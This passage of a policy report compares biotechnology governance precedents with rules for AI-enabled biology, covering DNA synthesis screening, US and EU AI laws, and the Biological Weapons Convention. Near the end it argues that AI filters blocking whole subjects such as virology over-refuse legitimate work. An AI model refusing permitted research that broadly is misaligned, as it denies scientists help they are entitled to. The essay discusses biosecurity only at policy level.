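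Judging by function should therefore catch more dangerous orders and raise fewer needless alarms, but it requires knowing what each sequence does. In 2010 the National Academies found that nobody could predict from a sequence alone whether it would make a microbe dangerous. Scientists know much more now, but many proteins still have no known function, and a gene's effect can depend on the organism that carries it. An industry group has been working on common standards since 2024. As of June 2026, according to Epstein and colleagues, it had published a plan but no standards or test sequences for comparing screening systems.

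Biological AI models that predict what a protein does could help by flagging dangerous sequences that resemble nothing on file. S. 3741 would have NIST research such models and build prototypes. But an attacker could also use a model that is good at recognizing dangerous functions to identify promising designs. A public list of dangerous sequences raises the same worry, and commenters on the draft of the 2023 guidance called such a list an information hazard. NIST will have to decide how much of its list and method to show to suppliers, who need them, and to outside scientists, who could find mistakes in them.

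### Rules in Britain and Europe

In October 2024, the British government issued voluntary guidance for everyone who makes, sells or uses synthetic DNA or RNA. It resembles the American guidance of 2023, but some details are stricter. For example, suppliers should ask customers to update their information every 18 months, and users should assess the risk of any sequence that could count as a harmful substance under British law.

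In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders, whoever its customers are. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

| Rule | Who would screen | Enforcement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
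| US policy, NSTM-6 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Loss of research funding, liability for fraud | Full force in October 2027 |
| US bill, S. 3741 | Anyone selling to people in the United States | Audits, damages of up to $750,000 | Before a Senate committee |
| EU Biotech Act | Anyone making or selling in the EU | Audits, fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Under negotiation |
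| UK guidance | All suppliers and users | None | In use since October 2024 |

The EU proposal is the strongest of the four. Under it, a company with yearly revenue of $100 million could face a fine of up to $5 million, more than six times the maximum in the American bill. NSTM-6's advantage is that the government has already adopted it and set a date. If both timetables hold, American scientists will have to use certified suppliers at about the time the EU finishes its law, and European suppliers will need more time to comply.

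Screening is less regulated elsewhere. A New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled because of a dispute over its rules on genetically modified organisms. China and India have large markets for synthetic DNA but no national screening policy. Some Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they screen to its standards.

### Cost, confidentiality and displacement

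Small suppliers have the strongest case for complaining about cost, because they must pay for software and specialists out of fewer sales. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the largest companies, which support it and can most easily afford it. Small suppliers can save money by using free screening software from IBBIS, the nonprofit that holds the restricted data from the Microsoft study, or from SecureDNA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They can also pay an outside firm to screen their orders. Someone must still examine difficult cases, so NIST's decisions about what to flag will affect small suppliers more than the price of software does.

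Epstein and colleagues describe a more basic objection, that screening requirements are largely for show. People who hold this view consider the risk low because universities and funders already supervise the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That is fair for a scientist at a large university, but not for a private buyer whom nobody supervises.

Confidentiality worries customers because an order can reveal a product that a company has not yet patented. SecureDNA encrypts both the order and the database and compares them in encrypted form, so the customer reveals nothing and nobody can search the database for a guide to dangerous sequences. S. 3741 would exempt customers' information from public records requests. These protections work well for the great majority of orders, which raise no alarm. If an order does raise one, a person has to look at it, and under NSTM-6 the FBI may hear about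 it. Eight years of stored orders would also be valuable to a thief, so the records that let investigators trace an attacker need their own protection.

The hardest objection is that strict rules will send dangerous buyers to suppliers in other countries. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and an American requirement is unlikely to be enough on its own. Mehta and Hopkins answer that the United States accounts for 30 to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. Foreign suppliers that want those customers would have to meet American standards, so US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

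That argument is good for ordinary trade but weaker for attackers, because a hostile buyer can look for suppliers that the rule doesn't reach. A rule that covers half of all orders may therefore not remove half the risk. The effect depends on how hard those suppliers are to find and whether they will ship to the buyer's country. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) takes account of this. Their organization, Sentinel Bio, funds biosecurity work and wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Because some suppliers would still fall short, it also wants policies and public statements to avoid identifying them. Publishing a supplier's failures would put pressure on it to improve, but would also show attackers where to order.

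ChinaTalk proposes reducing the number of suppliers that don't screen orders by putting screening on the agenda for talks between the United States and China. Neither government has a strong reason to want unscreened DNA on sale, and each could check the other's compliance more easily than it could check a promise about AI models. Distrust would still make it hard for suppliers in the two countries to warn each other about suspicious customers. A common screening standard would be easier to start with because it would not require suppliers to share customers' names.

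## How far the biotechnology precedents apply to AI

Synthesis screening carries over to AI with little change, because a supplier checks the molecule that someone has ordered, whatever designed it. Applying the other concepts takes more of an argument. People who offer Asilomar or biosafety levels as a model for AI rarely spell theirs out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI-enabled biology threatens the same harms as the biological research that governments already oversee.
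2. The people who need governing are alike.
3. Governments can control them by the same means.
4. So what worked for biology should work for AI-enabled biology.

The harms are alike in their effects, since an epidemic would be just as severe if a chatbot had helped to start it. Their causes are less alike, because the Asilomar rules dealt with accidents and AI companies worry mostly about misuse. The argument from precedent also assumes that the biological rules worked, which is hard to show for Asilomar because the research it restricted turned out to be fairly safe. But most of the disagreement is about who needs governing and how.

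### RAND's comparison with four technologies

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four technologies that people have proposed as models for governing it. The table gives Vermeer's view of the features that matter most for control.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
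| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer concluded that AI partly resembles each of these technologies but fully matches none of them, and that the best model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs enormous resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear control is the closest match, perhaps with an international agency. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to the private sector, as they did with the internet. If dangerous AI is cheap to build, Vermeer favors something like the governance of genetic engineering, in which scientists, companies and trusted bodies such as the National Academies agree on norms and write them into guidelines.

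Vermeer uses the history of encryption to warn against any policy that depends mainly on stopping the spread of software or model weights. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s, but determined users got it anyway, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Some products used deliberately weak encryption to satisfy the rules, which left security holes that researchers were still finding decades later.

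In both genetic engineering and AI, researchers themselves often warned of the dangers, and private developers looked to national and international bodies for guidance. But genetic engineers work with cells and human subjects, which strict laws already cover, and they largely agreed that the risks were real. In 2024, Vermeer saw no such agreement about AI.

The table's most surprising entry is that genetic engineering is not dual use. Vermeer considered the policies of the Asilomar period and deliberately set aside synthetic biology and biological weapons. This is fair for a study of Asilomar, but it leaves out the part of biology that most resembles AI-enabled biology, so the comparison is more useful for AI in general than for AI and pathogens.

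Vermeer also describes a pause that failed. After scientists developed CRISPR, a precise tool for editing genes, many asked colleagues not to make heritable changes to human embryos until there was agreement on safety and ethics. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. When scientists again proposed a moratorium, several leading colleagues called it unhelpful. Vermeer thinks the recombinant DNA pause succeeded because few people were involved and they argued about laboratory safety, which they could settle. Embryo editing involved more people, more money and ethical questions they could not agree on.

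Vermeer considered the AI pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in its open letter of March 2023, a halt to the largest training runs. Developers ignored the proposal, including many who had signed the letter. Vermeer concluded that a moratorium without agreement on the risks would probably fail, but that a serious incident might change this. Agreement on the risks has grown since then, and by late 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slower pace. But the embryo dispute suggests that agreement about a danger doesn't always lead to agreement to stop.

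### Who pays for the research

American rules on dangerous research apply mainly to people who take federal money. The University of Alberta virologist David Evans and colleagues showed how much research these rules leave out when they built horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature. The American drug company Tonix paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The paper appeared in the journal PLOS ONE in January 2018.

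Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people. The work still alarmed biosecurity specialists because it suggested that a skilled team could use similar methods to make smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated almost forty years earlier. Evans replied that experts already knew this was possible, much as they had known that poliovirus could be made. Critics also doubted the benefit, because safer smallpox vaccines were already available.

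The horsepox project fell outside American research policy because the laboratory was in Canada and the money was private. Horsepox was also missing from the government's list of 15 agents, so the same experiment would not have needed a DURC review even with a federal grant. The July 2026 policy covers the revival of any extinct agent, but a company that takes no federal money can still do such work in its own laboratory.

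Independence from grant funding, the exception in biology, is normal in AI. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Losing eligibility for life-science grants would hardly affect such a company. The claim that the people in the two fields are alike therefore fails for the largest AI developers, at least in cases where biologists obeyed a rule to keep their funding.

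The NIH precedent holds up better for biological AI models, because many of their developers are academics who need grants. A funding agency could require them to test a model before publishing it, as NIH required biologists to follow its Guidelines. The government has chosen not to use this power, since the July 2026 policy exempts most purely computational research.

Some rules on dangerous biology have applied to people whether or not they received grants. The Cambridge ordinance of 1977 applied to everyone in the city, and the select agent laws apply to anyone in the United States who holds a listed pathogen. These are better models for governing private AI companies than the NIH Guidelines, though people cite them less often.

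### Laws and promises that reach AI developers

As in the recombinant DNA dispute, local lawmakers have acted before Congress. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by the lawyer Tam. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and mainly protects employees who report risks.

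California's law explicitly counts expert-level help in making a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if that help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the technology policy think tank FPF, notes that under the California and New York laws the harm must come from a single incident. An epidemic should qualify as a single incident, but a slow series of small attacks might not.

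The California law applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Training Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24, a fiftieth of that, and it isn't a general-purpose model. So the law covers the chatbots that might advise a novice but not the specialized models that might help an expert design something new.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice names chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess. From August 2026, the European Commission was due to have the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in state and international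 rules that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such rules make a company's promises easier to enforce, but the company still writes most of them.

At the federal level there are only promises so far. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. It relies largely on measures such as safety checks by internal and outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire the outside auditors.

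Three bills would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table summarizes the differences that Hashim and colleagues describe.

| Bill | Who would test models | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards |
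| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet federal safety standards, accept liability for some harms and obey any limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act most closely resembles biology's select agent rules, since both require advance permission regardless of who funds the work. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further than the select agent rules by letting officials limit how quickly AI advances.

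According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. So far, the SAFE AI draft has one Republican sponsor and the other drafts have none. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, and California is already considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

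### Speed, copies, users and rivals

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, about as long as NIH took to turn the Asilomar recommendations into its Guidelines. That was reasonably quick for 1976, but AI companies released four new frontier models while Active Site was running a single laboratory trial. A rule tied to what models can do today could be out of date before it takes effect. The draft seems to have been written with this problem in mind, because it would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

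The timing of controls matters more for AI because models can be copied. Training a leading language model takes buildings full of specialized chips, which an inspector could find and count, so the nuclear comparison is reasonable until the model is released. Once a developer publishes the weights, the model spreads like encryption software. Biological AI models need far less computing power, and Vermeer thought hardware controls might fail for any dangerous model that people could build on ordinary computers. The nuclear comparison is therefore weakest for biological models, which could help an expert most.

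The number of users matters too. Suppose one person in a million would use AI to attempt mass harm. The expected number of such people is 0.001 among 1,000 laboratory workers and 100 among a chatbot's 100 million users. If each of those 100 people asks for help ten times and the safeguards miss 1% of requests, about ten of them will get at least one answer (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%). These figures are invented, and a company can ban someone after the first few attempts. Still, a safeguard good enough for a laboratory may be too weak for a public service, even if only a few of the people who got an answer could do anything with it.

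An AI company also has to judge people it has never met, while they wait for an answer. Fakti.bg's *The New Danger* reports that the requests Anthropic described blocking in September included work on forms of bird flu that could spread more easily among mammals. Anthropic acknowledges that such research can serve either medical or military purposes. The NSABB had expert members and a classified briefing, and it still took months to decide what to do about two papers on the same subject.

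Both fields are competitive, but AI is more so. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams were rivals, and both joined the pause of 2012. But they lost only some time by waiting, and nobody else was likely to take over their field in the meantime. An AI company that waits could lose customers and investors, and its government may fear losing ground to China. Vermeer suggests that international competition could be the greatest source of risk from AI development. Laws can hold all American companies back equally, but doing the same for countries would take an international agreement.

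### Laboratories as a shared point of control

Supporters of the biological precedents can reply that most of these differences concern the AI model, but the harm still depends on a physical organism. Someone has to obtain materials, grow the organism and keep it alive. The laboratory rules apply to that work whether the idea came from a journal, a colleague or an AI model. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*, a summary of an August 2026 Washington Post article, reports that experts still see a significant barrier between digital tools and real biological systems.

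This is the best reason to expect the biological precedents to help. Vermeer's history also supports it, because effective governance has tended to focus on physical things. Efforts to keep nuclear weapons from spreading relied more on tracking bomb materials than on guarding knowledge, because a leaked secret can't be taken back. In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever built or acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

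Bomb materials are rare and hard to make, while microbes grow by themselves and many are available in nature. Laboratory rules also do little to stop a hostile government that owns the laboratory. The shared checkpoint protects people only if it covers private buyers and laboratories, which current American rules mostly leave out.

According to UNN, about 30 specialists worked on biosecurity in the White House at the end of the Biden administration. By August 2026 there was a small group that included a part-time RAND employee, two people from the CIA and a junior fellow without access to classified information. Such a small staff is a practical weakness because the July policy relies on the White House to bring agencies together to monitor AI in biology.

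James Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, goes further than most who stress the physical barriers. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI doesn't change the reasons for not using them. An attacker cannot easily control a disease, which may infect the attacker's own side. This is a good argument about governments with populations to protect, but it is weaker when applied to a cult that wants mass death. Lewis also exaggerates when he says that hardly anyone has used such weapons. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. His claim that biological weapons are easy to make does not fit the failures of Aum Shinrikyo.

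### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is the main international control. It has 189 members, according to Fakti.bg. Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Israel has never signed. Members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification.

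The convention therefore bans weapons by their purpose and has no list of forbidden microbes. This makes it unusually durable, because it already covers a pathogen that an AI system designs next year if the people making it intend it as a weapon. But inspectors can't easily verify purpose, since the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and members may keep small amounts of dangerous agents to develop defenses. Lewis recounts that people working on early controls even considered restricting breweries, because their equipment could be used to make biological weapons.

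The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. It placed much of the work in a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat, and the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. After the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on tainted meat. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and the convention gave nobody the right to send inspectors. Other governments learned the program's size mainly from defectors. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the program.

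From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required members to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating and that visits could expose trade secrets and American biodefense work. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the convention essentially a gentleman's agreement and reports that some experts now think true verification may be impossible.

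An international promise not to use AI for biological weapons would also be hard to verify, because an outsider looking at a data center can't tell whether a model is being used to design a vaccine or a pathogen. A promise about something inspectors can count, such as the number of chips or the size of a training run, would be easier to check. But it wouldn't cover what the models are used for, and it would miss small biological models.

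### Using AI to check the treaty

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone ..." This surprised diplomats, because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant," according to Fluegel.

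Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by a longtime observer of the convention's meetings, recounts that the US government published no plan and submitted no working paper to the talks that December. American officials instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries prepare their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA screening. He said only that AI could possibly support verification eventually, and his closing call for new thinking on verification did not mention AI. The annual meeting of members lasted a single day because Russia had blocked its agenda.

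Fluegel had urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opportunity, even if the technical idea had little substance. For instance, AI could help poorer countries complete their reports, which would also promote American technology. That was sensible advice, but the sceptical account in The Trench has held up better. Shortly before the August 2026 session, CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, noted that Iran had submitted the only working paper so far, about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

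Governments have never agreed to let outsiders collect the most important data, which is a deeper problem for the idea than a lack of follow-up. Verification, as Georgetown Security Studies Review describes it, needs an agreed process for collecting data, analyzing them and following up on the findings. AI could speed up the analysis and might notice patterns in publications or trade records that people would miss, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. Members would also have to trust the system, which may be difficult if one of them built it.

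The wider negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention are moving slowly. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the August session ended with only a brief procedural report, and the working group's main report was still under revision. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on a body to review new science and technology for the convention's members, and reports that only five negotiating days remained to finish recommendations for a major review in 2027. The final session was due in December. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) calls for any new measures to cover AI-enabled risks, along with threats to farming and equipment.

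Lewis doubts that a separate agreement on AI and biological weapons is realistic. Countries would first have to agree on the danger and the need to act, as Washington and Moscow did about nuclear war after the Cuban missile crisis. The talks would have to include China but otherwise stay small, since each extra participant makes agreement harder. Lewis thinks neither China nor Russia is ready for serious discussions, and that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. This is a good case against expecting a broad treaty soon, but it is less persuasive against narrow cooperation, such as common standards for DNA screening, which would not require China or the United States to reveal or slow its work on AI.

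### Risk, values and interests

The convention's members are still divided over how freely countries should trade biological materials, equipment and expertise. Some want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse transfers that might contribute to weapons. A better estimate of the risk would not settle the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about what rich countries owe poor ones.

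On one view, many of the disputes since the 1970s were conducted in the language of risk but were also about who should decide, who would profit and what science is for. The dispute over access to the H5N1 results, for example, was partly about what countries that supply virus samples should get in return. On the embryo debate, Vermeer cites the legal scholar Valerie Bonham's observation that questions of safety can become a way to avoid ethical questions that seem impossible to settle. Jasanoff and Hurlbut made much the same complaint about Asilomar.

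If this view is right, a committee of technical experts can't resolve the argument about AI either, because experiments can't determine how much risk is worth accepting for economic growth. Deciding who may use a powerful biology model also affects which countries and laboratories can compete, and a biologist at a little-known university may find it harder to prove a legitimate need than one at Harvard. According to AP, Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which most voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced how they voted.

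When the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity split in 2012, its members disagreed mainly about facts. Most of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had doubted the danger until they studied it. Evidence does change minds, especially when few people have a stake in the answer. It is likely to change fewer minds about AI, because so many people have a stake in it.

### What "dual use" leaves out

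Some virologists object to the term "dual use" because it classifies research by how it might be misused, so the discussion starts with the harm and the benefits sound like an excuse. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarizes an article in Nature by Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, who propose updating dual-use policies for AI while acknowledging the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses. Doctors already use altered viruses to deliver gene therapy, and researchers have used AI to design viruses that attack harmful bacteria.

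The complaint has merit because the harm done by caution is easy to miss. An outbreak caused by an experiment would be widely reported, but nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a delayed vaccine had arrived sooner. Reviewers also have good reason to refuse too much, because they may lose their careers for approving a dangerous project but probably won't hear again about a valuable one they blocked.

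Scientists who seek funding have reasons to exaggerate the benefits of their research, and people outside the laboratory would bear much of the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby compare an experiment with safer uses of the same money. By that test, the general value of virology doesn't justify every experiment with a virus.

Formal reviews of experiments already take benefits into account, including under the July 2026 policy. The objection applies more strongly to AI filters that block whole subjects such as virology, because these filters usually have no information about who is asking or what disease the answer might help cure.
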